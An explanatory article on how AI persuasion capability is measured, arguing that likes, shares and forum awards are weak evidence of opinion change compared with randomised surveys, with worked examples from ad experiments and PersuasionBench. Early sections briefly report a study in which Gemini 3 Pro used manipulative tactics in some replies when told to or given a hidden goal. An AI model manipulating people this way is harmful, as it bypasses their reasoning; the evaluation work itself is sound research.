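# Why engagement metrics are weak evidence when evaluating AI persuasion capability

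## What does it mean to say that an AI system can persuade?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write arguments and hold conversations for this purpose, and a growing number of researchers try to measure how good they are at it. Some count visible reactions to a model's writing, such as likes, shares, comments or upvotes, collectively called engagement metrics. Some ask readers how convincing they found an argument. Others ask people for their opinion before and after they read the argument. These measures are easy to confuse because people can call a speech "persuasive" when it drew applause, when good judges admire it, or when it changed votes.

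Evaluators want to measure a model's persuasion capability, which is how far it can change the attitudes, beliefs or behaviour of people exposed to what it writes. Developers want this measurement because some of them base decisions on it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks for which the company sets capability thresholds. Governments are interested too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in what *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls probably the largest public study of its kind.

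Writers draw the line between persuasion and manipulation differently. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reserves "persuasion" for influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject. The dispute matters less for measurement than one might expect, because a changed survey answer looks the same however the model caused it.

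### Attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour

Social psychologists distinguish between attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour, any of which a persuader might change. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, define an attitude as an evaluation, meaning how strongly a person is for or against something. A belief is a judgement of how likely something is to have a certain property or consequence. An intention is a willingness to perform an act, and behaviour is the act itself.

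Suppose a city proposes to charge drivers for entering the centre. A resident may come to believe that the charge would cut traffic and still dislike it, because she drives to work. A chatbot that taught her the traffic figures would have changed her belief but not her attitude. She might also come to support the charge and intend to sign a petition for it, but never sign it.

Attitudes, intentions and behaviour are only loosely related. Albarracín and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which attitudes and behaviour correlated at 0.52 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in attitude therefore account for a little over a quarter (0.52 squared) of the differences in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2022) report in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* that medium-to-large changes in intention go with only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. How well attitudes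 predict behaviour also depends on the setting. In an example from the textbook chapter *Attitudes, Behavior, and Persuasion*, a 16-year-old tells her parents that she hates smoking, which is a poor guide to what she will do when her friends offer her a cigarette.

Anyone who claims that a model persuades people needs to specify what it changes in them, and in the AI literature this is mostly attitudes. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve comparisons between models and human persuaders. By their coding, ten comparisons measured attitudes, one measured an intention, and one measured a behaviour.

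### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* presents a model of public opinion in which people must *receive* a message before it can persuade them. Receiving a message means being exposed to it and comprehending it, according to the axiom quoted in Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*. People then *accept* or reject the message, depending heavily on the values they already hold. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) traces this two-step account of attitude change to older work and lists a 1968 study by McGuire among its sources.

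Reception fails more often than people who follow politics tend to assume. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) studied the 1988 Canadian election, in which a proposed free trade agreement with the United States dominated the campaign. Only about half of the voters surveyed could say which parties and leaders wanted closer ties with the United States. The share was 65% among the third of voters who knew most about politics and 30% among the third who knew least. Dobrzynska and Blais found little support for another part of Zaller's model, the claim that well-informed voters are better at screening out messages that clash with their values. Zaller maintains that the model's core still works. Evaluating AI persuasion requires only the distinction between receiving and accepting a message, which holds whether or not he is right.

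In a typical capability test, researchers all but guarantee reception by recruiting people, usually for pay, and putting the chatbot in front of them. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with it. Because nearly all participants are exposed to the model's messages, the test measures how far they accept what it tells them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, observe that research on AI persuasion has concentrated almost entirely on this acceptance step.

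A model's real-world impact depends on both how much it persuades each person and how many people it reaches. If a conversation shifts participants' opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and 1% of adults have that conversation, average adult opinion moves by 0.08 points. This assumes that people who use the chatbot in daily life respond as the recruits did. A highly persuasive model can therefore have almost no impact, particularly since, as Simon argues, getting people's attention is harder than getting their agreement. Conversely, a weak argument that reaches a hundred million people may shift more opinion in total than a strong one that reaches a few thousand.

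Capability also differs from what a model does without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues call a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics its *propensity* and the resulting change in people its *efficacy*. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

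### The persuasive effect

Suppose a resident, Maria, has just discussed the congestion charge with a chatbot and now puts her support at 60 out of 100. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between 60 and the number she would have given at the same moment had she spent the time on something else. If Y(1) is her answer after the persuasive chat and Y(0) is her answer without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can compute this difference, because Maria either had the conversation or did not, so only one of the two answers exists.

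What researchers can estimate is an average over many people:

persuasive effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E is the average over everyone in the population under study. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the formula can also be written as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. This makes the problem solvable because we no longer need both answers from the same person. We can get the average with the chatbot from one group and the average without it from another.

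The groups have to be comparable, however. Suppose researchers simply compared residents who had chosen to discuss the charge with a chatbot with residents who had not. They would get

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | chose the chat] + (E[Y(0) | chose the chat] − E[Y(0) | did not]),

where the vertical bar means "among those who". The term in brackets is the gap that would have separated the two sorts of resident even if no chatbot existed. People who seek out a conversation about road charges may well be keener on them to begin with. Random assignment removes the bracket. If a coin toss decides who gets the persuasive chat, the toss has no connection with anyone's prior views, and the groups differ only by chance. The average in the chat group minus the average in the comparison group is then an unbiased estimate of the persuasive effect.

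An unbiased estimate is correct on average across all the possible random assignments, as a four-person example shows. Without a chatbot, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev would answer 20, 40, 48 and 72. With it, they would answer 30, 50, 60 and 72. The true effects are 10, 10, 12 and 0, which average 8. Researchers can see only one answer from each person, so they randomly assign two people to the chatbot and use the other two for comparison. If Ana and Ben get the chatbot, the result is 40 − 60 = −20, and the chatbot appears to backfire. If Carla and Dev get it, the result is 66 − 30 = 36. The results of the six possible assignments average 8, but any single one can be far off, which is why real studies use hundreds or thousands of participants.

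Asking everyone for their opinion beforehand also helps. Suppose none of the four would have changed their opinion without the chatbot. If the researchers compare changes in opinion instead of final answers, the six possible results range only from 5 to 11, because differences in people's starting opinions no longer affect the comparison.

### What the comparison group does

Without a comparison group, a change in people's attitudes from before to after can be mistaken for the effect of an AI system. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured the attitudes of 835 people before and after one of five conditions. People in the GPT-4 group moved by 0.0547 on the study's attitude scale, which by itself looks like a modest success, but people in the neutral control group moved by 0.0563. A shift of that size evidently didn't require persuasion by GPT-4. A model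 trained first on conspiracy material and then, in two stages, for persuasion produced a change of 0.1850, or 0.1287 after subtracting the control group's change.

A control condition is whatever the comparison group receives in place of the persuasive content, and it determines which influences the measured effect includes. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video on an unrelated subject, as did *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested chatbots from four companies. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants chatted with the model about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and a pleasant chat with a chatbot on any subject might have changed views on those topics. Using the travel chat as the control removes that influence from the measured effect, which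 a video would not have done. The control group in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) recorded a short spoken statement of their own views, which separates the model's influence from the effect of thinking about the topic.

Akbulut and colleagues used a harder comparison. Their control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the result measures how much more a conversation with the model persuades than a one-sided text does. A model could persuade people and still show an effect of zero. The same applies to comparisons with human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference of almost exactly zero between models and people, but those people may themselves persuade quite well.

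### Units

Suppose the congestion-charge study now has 2,000 residents, and the control group averages 45 and the chatbot group 53, an effect of 8 scale points. If 42% of the control group and 55% of the chatbot group answer above the midpoint of 50, support is 13 *percentage points* higher in the chatbot group, which is the difference between the two percentages. It is also 31 *percent* higher, since 13 is 31% of 42, and a headline may use this larger number. The number of supporters gained depends on how many people were near the midpoint, because a move from 49 to 51 adds a supporter but a much larger move from 5 to 40 does not.

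Some studies, including one by Akbulut and colleagues, report odds ratios. The odds of support are 55 to 45 in the chatbot group and 42 to 58 in the control group, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

Effects measured in scale points are hard to compare between studies, because one team may use a 0–100 slider and another five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers therefore often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25, the 8-point effect becomes 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. This ratio is called Cohen's d, and Hedges' g adds a correction for small samples. Hölbling and colleagues had to calculate such figures from published statistics, because none of the studies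 they pooled had reported them. Individual changes in opinion often spread less widely than the opinions themselves, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes the same shift look bigger, so it helps to know which one a study used.

Chen and colleagues found that, compared with the unrelated video, their chatbot raised support for immigrants by 0.363 points on an index of three five-point questions, or about 9% of the scale's four-point range. On one of those questions, about college tuition, the share in support rose by roughly 13 percentage points. In the study with the AI Security Institute that Simon describes, the average shift relative to a control group was around 10 points out of 100.

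### The measures in use

The formula leaves open what Y is. Evaluators have filled it, or dispensed with the formula altogether, using the following measures.

| Measure | What it records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and shares | Visible reactions to content | While the content circulates |
| Forum awards, such as the delta on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView | A user's public statement that a comment changed their view | After reading, if the user chooses to give one |
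| Ratings and votes | Perceived persuasiveness: how convincing people find a message, or which of two they find more convincing | Usually straight after reading |
| Retrospective self-report | People's own account of whether their view changed | Once, after exposure |
| Pre/post survey | Answers to the same attitude question, asked twice | Before and after exposure, sometimes again weeks later |
| Observed behaviour | An act, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus | After exposure, at once or later |

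What a study measures is separate from how it is designed. A platform could show two versions of a post to randomly chosen users and count the likes, and the difference would be a sound estimate of the effect on likes, but not on opinions. A research team could carefully survey people's opinions before and after exposure to a model and learn how much they had changed, but without a control group it would not know how much of the change the model caused.

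## Do likes, shares and clicks track changes of opinion?

A platform records a like when it shows a post to someone who notices it and decides to press the button. That person need not have changed her mind. Someone who has wanted a congestion charge for years can like a post supporting one, while an opponent whom the post has just persuaded may scroll on without reacting, perhaps because her friends would see the like.

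Few people react at all. In one field experiment, an ad asking Facebook users to download an app appeared 710,445 times and drew 799 likes and 4,052 clicks, according to the McCombs School of Business' *On Facebook Ads, Users May Dislike ‘Likes’*. That is one like for every 889 appearances and one click for every 175. The counts don't show whether the people who did nothing found the ad convincing, found it irritating or never looked at it.

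Likes also don't show what people would have thought without the post (the counterfactual). Comparing likes with those of a control group can't show this either, because people who never see a post can't like it. If Tom likes the post about the congestion charge, that is decent evidence that he approved of the post when he saw it, but not that it changed his view of the charge. A thousand more likes wouldn't help, because each would lack the same information.

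### Two posts

Suppose two posts argue for a congestion charge. Post A is a rousing slogan, and Post B answers drivers' usual objections. Each reaches 7,000 people who already support the charge and 3,000 who oppose it. An opponent counts as converted if she supports the charge after seeing the post and would not have supported it otherwise.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from 7,000 supporters | 350 (5%) | 70 (1%) |
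| Likes from 3,000 opponents | 6 (0.2%) | 15 (0.5%) |
| Total likes | 356 | 85 |
| Opponents converted | 15 (0.5%) | 120 (4%) |

Post A gets more than four times as many likes as Post B but converts only an eighth as many people. The rankings differ because most of the likes come from supporters, whom neither post can convert. Supporters account for 350 of A's 356 likes and 70 of B's 85. Only 15 opponents liked B, so at least 105 of the 120 people it converted did not like it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the like counts that A is persuasive or that B is not.

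Counting only opponents' likes would help a little. B would then lead 15 to 6, which is the right order but understates an eightfold difference. But a public like count does not separate supporters from opponents, and an opponent may like a post because it is funny.

The numbers in this example are invented, so they can't show how real posts behave. If 6% of supporters had liked Post B, it would have had 435 likes and led on both measures. The example shows only that a like count mixes two audiences in unknown proportions, so it may rank posts correctly or backwards. How often it ranks them backwards depends on what determines real like counts.

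### Whom the platform shows the post to

Each time Meta can show an ad to a Facebook or Instagram user, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and on the ad's relevance, as estimated by Meta's models. Relevance includes the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. An advertiser who asks for engagement will therefore reach people who tend to engage.

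Similar posts can draw very different rates of engagement depending on whom the platform shows them to. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) describe two Facebook campaigns that they ran in early 2025 with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. For the first, they asked Facebook to find people who were likely to react, comment or share. The posts reached about 135,000 people and drew about 12,000 reactions, 1,500 direct comments and 650 shares, or roughly ten for every hundred people. For the second, they reused some of the same posts but asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible. Among users who saw a version without comments, the rate was about two for every ten thousand people, roughly 500 times lower. The campaigns also differed in their neighbourhoods and range of topics, so the change of objective may not account for the whole gap.

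Platforms complicate comparisons between posts in the same way. Suppose Facebook's models predict that supporters of the congestion charge will respond best to Post B, so Facebook shows it to 9,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents. At the same rates as before, the post gets 95 likes instead of 85 and converts 40 people instead of 120, although its text is unchanged. Researchers call it *divergent delivery* when a platform shows different versions of an ad to different kinds of people. A difference in results may then come from the audience instead of the content.

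Even in a randomised test, two versions of an ad can reach different kinds of people. When an advertiser compares two versions in a Meta A/B test, random assignment determines which users *could* see each version, but the delivery algorithm picks which of them *do*. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 such tests and compared the people who saw each version on many characteristics, including age, gender and the numerical profile that Meta uses to target ads. If the audiences had differed only by chance, about 5% of these comparisons would have been statistically significant, but 25% were, and 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

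Burtch and colleagues found no such imbalance in 3,204 of Meta's "Lift" tests, which compare an ad with no ad. Only 0.16% of the differences between the groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Meta runs the same selection process for the control group and removes the ad just before it would appear, so both groups consist of people the algorithm selected.

Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, and they present divergent delivery as an intended feature. An A/B test measures an ad's performance together with the delivery it gets, which is what an advertiser wants to know. Someone comparing two model-written posts wants to separate the effect of the text from the effect of delivery. Burtch and colleagues argue that careful settings can largely achieve this, and they detected no imbalance in tests where every version had identical settings, such as budget, targeting and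 placement. Such tests are rare. Only three in the large sample qualified, and a search over two years found 17 more.

### Who reacts

Among people who notice a post, those who react to it differ from those who don't. All the posts in Donati and Song's first campaign took progressive positions. In strongly Democratic areas about 10% of the people reached left a reaction, such as a like or a heart, compared with 7.5% in strongly Republican areas. Most of these reactions were friendly. The gap most likely arose because more people in Democratic areas already agreed with the posts.

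Comments followed the opposite pattern, with about 0.8% of people commenting in Democratic areas and 1.3% in Republican ones. Supportive comments stayed at around 0.3% everywhere, so the additional comments in Republican areas came from people who did not endorse the posts. Nearly 80% of the comments there were negative in tone and almost half were offensive. Across the campaign, fewer than one in five comments included a reason for the view expressed. A total that combines reactions and comments therefore counts both approval and anger, and a post can raise its total by provoking either.

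The commenters were also a small and lopsided group. Men commented more than three times as often as women, while women reacted about one and a half times as often as men, according to Donati and Song's April 2026 draft, *Social Media Comments*. A post that happened to reach more men would have drawn more comments without being any more convincing. Donati and Song treat these differences as descriptive. Facebook's algorithm had selected the people being compared, and the figures don't explain why men and women responded differently.

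### Reactions that follow earlier reactions

People also react to each other's reactions. A comment may have many upvotes because it is good, or because a few early votes attracted more. Ordinary data can't show which, so Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site that resembles Reddit. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Because they chose the comments at random, those that got an artificial boost were on average no better than the rest.

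Muchnik and colleagues found that an artificial positive rating made readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively, and that the boosted comments' final ratings averaged 25% higher. Artificial negative ratings had no comparable effect, because other users corrected them. The herding came partly from people who judged the comment differently and partly from people who would otherwise not have voted. In a 2013 blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor describes this as path dependence, meaning that a final score depends on what happened to come first. A lucky start may therefore be the whole reason one comment's rating ends up 25% higher than another's. Evaluations that score a model's comments by their upvotes have the same problem.

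Herding affects some engagement metrics more than others. Huang and Lin, in *Do More Likes Lead to More Clicks?*, ran a field experiment with ads on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. Users saw an ad with no likes, one like, or all the likes it had collected. The experiment covered more than 5.5 million ad views across 82 ads, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Lin teaches. Showing one like raised the rates of both likes and clicks by nearly one percentage point. Showing more than one increased likes further but not clicks.

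Huang and Lin attribute the split to likes being public and clicks being private. A user may like an ad to go along with others who can see her do it. Nobody sees her click, so she clicks only if she thinks the ad is worth her time. One like from somebody else suggests that it might be. When there are many likes, she may suspect that those people were going along with each other too, and stop treating their likes as evidence. In follow-up laboratory studies, participants were less willing to click after a suggestion that the likes reflected peer pressure.

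Showing more likes on an ad can raise one engagement metric for that ad without changing another. A researcher who uses engagement as a proxy for persuasion then has to choose between the two metrics, and can't tell from the counts which one better reflects persuasion.

### Hostile comments that raised engagement and lowered support

Donati and Song's second campaign is the clearest demonstration that engagement and support can diverge. In March and April 2025, they showed an ad about environmental justice to about one million Facebook users and varied the comments underneath. Users saw no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written the comments during the first campaign. Donati and Song balanced the numbers of shares and reactions displayed, and their software hid new comments from other users as soon as they arrived.

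Divergent delivery could have spoiled the comparison, so the researchers gave each version the same budget, launched all versions at the same time, tried to show the ad only once to each person, and asked Facebook to optimize for reach instead of engagement. They also kept the campaign running until it had reached, by their most cautious estimate, over 95% of the users in the chosen areas, which left the algorithm little room to choose who saw the ad.

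The four groups matched on gender and age, but they might have differed in other ways. Burtch and colleagues could check many more characteristics from inside Meta. However, Facebook hides the comments on an ad until a user opens it, so their content can't influence how many people open the ad. That rate was almost identical for all three versions with comments. If the algorithm had sent the versions to different kinds of people, the rate would probably have differed.

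Facebook's figures don't measure opinions, so Donati and Song added a survey experiment with a separate group. They recruited 5,077 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and analysed 3,868 after removing those who failed an attention check or did not finish. Each participant saw three of the racial justice posts with no comments, supportive comments or opposing comments, then answered questions about the organisation and its causes. Participants were also entered in a lottery for $100 and could commit part of any winnings to Color of Change.

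| Outcome | No comments | Change with supportive comments | Change with opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: opened the ad | 0.254% | +0.049 points | +0.048 points |
| Facebook: reacted, commented or shared | 0.020% | No clear change | +0.009 points (43%) |
| Facebook: clicked the link | 0.228% | No clear change | +0.034 points (15%) |
| Survey: attitudes to the organisation and its causes | – | No clear change | −0.12 standard deviations |
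| Survey: pledged a donation | 73% | No clear change | −5.3 points (7.2%) |

The figures in the table come from the September 2026 revision. In the April draft, Donati and Song reported a rise of roughly 45% in interactions (reactions, comments and shares combined) and a 7.5% fall in donations.

Users can see how many comments an ad has without opening it, and a visible comment count raised the share who opened the ad by about a fifth, whatever the comments said. Only opposing comments then led more people to react and to click on the link. An advertiser choosing between the versions by engagement would have picked the one with opposing comments. In the survey, that version reduced donations among both Democrats and Republicans and made attitudes less favourable to the cause.

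Most of the extra interactions on Facebook were friendly. When Donati and Song collected interactions directly from the posts, they measured an increase of 0.0082 percentage points, of which 0.0075 came from likes, hearts, shares and supportive comments. They suggest that people who already agreed with the ad may have wanted to say so after seeing others attack it. If that is right, an attack on the message would have increased even the positive reactions, so counting only those would not solve the problem.

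The 43% rise is from a tiny baseline. In a group of about 265,000 people, an increase of 0.009 percentage points amounts to roughly two dozen additional interactions. The difference between opposing and supportive comments remains statistically significant under a more conservative test, as does the corresponding difference in clicks. Even so, a large percentage change in likes can reflect the behaviour of a few dozen people out of hundreds of thousands.

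The study's survey and Facebook results are also less comparable than the table suggests. Everyone in the survey's comment groups saw the comments, whereas only around 0.3% of users on Facebook opened the ad. The hostile comments therefore probably had a much smaller average effect on opinion among the million Facebook users than in the survey. Every survey participant saw the posts, so the experiment measures the effect of adding comments to a post, not whether the posts themselves persuaded anyone. Donati and Song also caution that they studied only one organisation and one issue. Their results refute the assumption that more engagement must mean more support, but they don't show how often the two diverge.

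### Comparing engagement and persuasion across videos

To learn how often engagement and persuasion diverge, one would measure both for many messages and look at the correlation. Harmony Labs, a nonprofit that studies the influence of media, did this with 18 videos promoting progressive positions on issues from immigration to tax reform. Campaigns & Elections covered the project in *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* before the 2018 American midterm elections. The project's team advertised the videos on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and time spent.

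Coffman's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* describes how a company called Swayable measured the persuasive effects of political videos. In a survey of 10,000 people, some watched one of the videos, while a control group watched something unrelated, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Both groups then said whether they agreed with the video's message and would act on it. The difference between the groups' answers was the video's persuasion score. Swayable found no correlation between these scores and the videos' engagement metrics.

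Engagement did not match persuasion for two videos about DACA, a programme that protects from deportation people who came to the United States illegally as children. "Heartache", which showed crying children separated from their parents, was among the most engaging videos, but the most conservative participants who watched it supported DACA less than the control group did. "What Would You Do?", a sarcastic split-screen video full of pop culture references, drew far less engagement on Facebook but increased support even among the most conservative participants.

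Swayable sells persuasion tests, and Coffman's article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration, so the company has a commercial interest in concluding that engagement metrics are no substitute. That doesn't make the result wrong, and a comparison with a control group is the right way to measure persuasion. But Coffman claims that the scattered dots on the company's charts prove there is no correlation at all, and 18 videos are too few to prove that.

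With 18 data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 before a conventional test can distinguish it from zero. Errors in the persuasion scores make a real correlation harder still to detect. If 10,000 people were divided evenly among the videos, with half of each group in the control condition, each score would rest on about 280 viewers and 280 controls. Its standard error would be around 0.085 standard deviations, so an effect would need to be about twice that size to stand out clearly from chance. Random error in one measure shrinks the observed correlation:

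observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is real)

If half of the variation between the persuasion scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5), which the test would probably miss. Swayable plotted dozens of combinations of videos and audiences, but points for the same video are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate videos would.

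The test does make it unlikely that likes track persuasion closely enough to replace the survey. Nathaniel Lubin, who designed the project with Peter Koechley, told Campaigns & Elections that the best videos overall were neither the most engaging nor the most persuasive. He also said that even experienced people often guessed wrong about what would work.

### When engagement does carry information

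Engagement is a good measure when it is itself the goal. Political campaigns run some ads to collect donations or recruit volunteers, and Coffman points out that for these ads they can simply count how many people donate or sign up. A click through to the donation page is only one step away from a donation.

Donati and Song's figures illustrate why the purpose matters. Opposing comments raised clicks by 15% and lowered the share of people willing to donate by 7.2%. If the additional visitors were as likely to give as the others, the number of donors would rise by about 7% (1.15 × 0.928 = 1.07), even though the comments damaged the organisation's standing with the public. Donati and Song doubt that the additional visitors would be as likely to give, since proportionally more of them came from conservative areas. If none of them gave, the number of donors would fall by 7.2%. Clicks are informative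 about traffic in either case, but the organisation would need other data to find out how many of the additional visitors donate.

Reactions can also inform people who know little else about what they are seeing. HKUST reports that additional likes in the WeChat experiment increased clicks on ads for lesser-known brands but added little for famous ones. This result concerns the effect of displayed likes on later viewers' clicks, so it gives no reason to think that the ads with the most likes had changed the most opinions.

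Lubin thinks engagement and persuasion might go together for some brands, because people who engage more deeply with a brand's content may be more open to its influence, but he cited no data for this. Companies that want to turn the people who like their Facebook pages into more active customers have to advertise to them as well, according to Tulane University's *Facebook ‘likes’ don’t work like marketers think they do*, which describes a study led by Tulane's Daniel Mochon. People who like a brand's page may well buy more than people who don't, but they may have liked the page because they were already customers.

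Time spent is arguably more relevant to persuasion than likes are. Lubin was most interested in this metric, reasoning that content can't affect people who spend no time with it. Time spent indicates exposure, but not whether the message worked. In Donati and Song's survey, participants spent about 40% longer on the posts when there were comments underneath, and the increase was much the same for supportive and opposing comments. Only the opposing comments changed participants' attitudes, moving them away from the position the posts argued for.

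## What have AI evaluations scored on likes and forum awards shown?

Two prominent evaluations have scored language models on the reactions of real social media users. PersuasionBench treats the more-liked of two similar tweets as the more persuasive. An experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView counted deltas, which users award to comments they say changed their view. A delta is much better evidence of persuasion than a like, but the experiment lost more than half of its posts and had no randomised comparison between AI and human comments.

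### How PersuasionBench works

In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), a team based at Adobe, tried to separate the effect of wording from the effects of who is speaking, to whom and when. Companies often tweet much the same message twice in different words. The team treated these pairs as natural experiments, in which ordinary events happen to produce something like a controlled comparison.

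They started with about 168 million company tweets posted between 2007 and January 2023. They removed replies, tweets from before 2015, very short tweets and tweets with fewer than four likes, then filtered out unsuitable accounts, such as those that mostly share news. This left 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts. From these they formed 1.57 million pairs. The two tweets in each pair came from the same account within 45 days of each other, had similar content, and differed by at least 40 percentiles in likes.

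The benchmark's simulation tasks test whether a model can predict likes. In one task, the model picks which tweet in a pair got more likes, so guessing would be right half the time. In another, it sorts a single tweet into a low, medium or high band. The generation tasks test whether a model can write tweets that people will like. The model might be given the less-liked tweet of a pair to improve, or some keywords and a target number of likes. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers' own model rewrites a tweet announcing a new KFC chicken sandwich.

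Predictions are easy to mark because the real like counts are known. A newly written tweet has no like count, so Singh and colleagues score it indirectly. They check how closely its text matches the tweet that did get more likes, and they ask a judge model called the Oracle which of two tweets would do better. To build the Oracle, they trained Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the like data. The Oracle's verdicts then determine each competitor's Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If one competitor's rating is d points higher than another's, its chance of beating the other is

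1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

### What the scores mean

GPT-4o wins roughly 36% of its contests with the best human persuader, but the paper's abstract mistakenly reports that it "loses only 36%" of them. GPT-4o's rating is 1251 and the human rating is 1357, a gap of 106 points, which gives the human side about a 65% chance of winning. The body of the paper puts that chance at 64%.

The paper's rating for the "best human persuader" belongs to the more-liked tweet in each pair, whoever wrote it, so it doesn't describe any one person. Several of the paper's other findings also look different when you replace "persuasive" with what the researchers measured.

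| Finding as reported | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Most models are barely better than chance at simulating persuasion | Models without special training picked the more-liked of two tweets between 40% and 62% of the time |
| GPT-4o is the most capable persuader among the existing models tested | The Oracle expected GPT-4o's tweets to get more likes than those of the other existing models |
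| A small model can become more persuasive than much larger ones | The Oracle's ratings give a 13-billion-parameter model trained on company tweets about a 58% chance of beating GPT-4o |

The small model may have won partly because the Oracle was the judge. Singh and colleagues built both models from Vicuna and trained both on data about likes from the same collection of tweets. If both learned the same errors about what people like, the Oracle would give the small model higher scores for those errors.

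The Oracle also predicts likes imperfectly. It picked the more-liked of two real tweets only 81% to 82% of the time, even though the pairs had a large gap in likes and its training data included the tweets reserved for testing. Singh and colleagues say they included the test data on purpose, to measure success under ideal conditions.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs closer regulation. Singh and colleagues argue from the small model's success that such thresholds miss much of a model's social impact. Their results suggest that a small model can learn to write tweets that people would like. Training on opinion data might also make small models better at changing minds, but a benchmark scored on likes can't show this.

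A poor PersuasionBench score would be equally hard to interpret, because a model that writes dull tweets about chicken sandwiches might still be very persuasive in a ten-minute conversation about immigration. It would be a mistake to use the benchmark to declare a model either safe or dangerous.

### The case for using likes

Singh and colleagues chose likes partly because testing persuasion on people is expensive. A study with human participants can cover only a few topics and models, whereas software can cheaply score each new model on thousands of tweets. The researchers also object that human studies ignore the speaker, the audience, the time and the channel. Likes, by contrast, come from people who came across the message on a real platform and could see who had sent it.

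They doubt that expert judgement would be a good substitute. They compared how much marketers at one large company spent on each of more than 1,000 ads with the ads' results, treating spending as a sign of the marketers' confidence. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Budgets depend on more than confidence, but these figures give little reason to think that marketers know in advance which ads will succeed.

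The pairing method also compares tweets from the same account, which removes the advantage that famous brands have in getting likes regardless of what they write. Singh and colleagues found that the hour and day of posting explained 11% of the variation in likes in the unfiltered data, but only 1.3% in the final dataset.

The paired tweets still differ in other ways. Companies don't choose their wording at random, and a tweet may do well because of something that happened in the weeks since the earlier version. Early likes can also attract more likes, and Twitter's algorithm influences who sees each tweet. PersuasionBench is therefore a reasonable but imperfect test of how wording affects likes. Its 1.57 million pairs also don't measure whether anyone who liked a tweet changed their mind.

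### Does the benchmark predict changes of opinion?

Singh and colleagues anticipate the objection that they measured engagement rather than persuasion. They reply that the models rank similarly on other tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order. They also say GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 is consistent with the results of OpenAI's test on ChangeMyView posts, in which people rate arguments.

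When two tasks rank models in the same order, that is weak evidence that they measure the same skill. More capable models tend to be better at many things, so rankings by persuasion and by arithmetic might also agree.

Most of the other tasks also concern engagement. In one, models predicted how many people would view a company's blog posts and how long they would stay. In another, models predicted whether users would upvote AI-written captions for their own social media posts. Those upvotes measure only users' satisfaction with the captions. A third task involved adapting tweets to audiences in other countries.

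Only the remaining task used opinions, which came from a 2024 study by Anthropic. Participants in that study gave their view of a policy on a seven-point scale, read an AI-written argument, and gave their view again. Singh and colleagues showed models each participant's initial opinion and the argument, and asked them to predict the final opinion. Their own model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real answers, compared with 0.07 for Vicuna before the additional training and 0.51 for GPT-4o.

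A model can do well at this task without predicting whom an argument will persuade. If five participants start with opinions of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the argument moves only the third person, from 4 to 5, a model that repeated everyone's initial opinion would achieve a correlation of about 0.96 with their final opinions, despite missing the only person who changed her mind.

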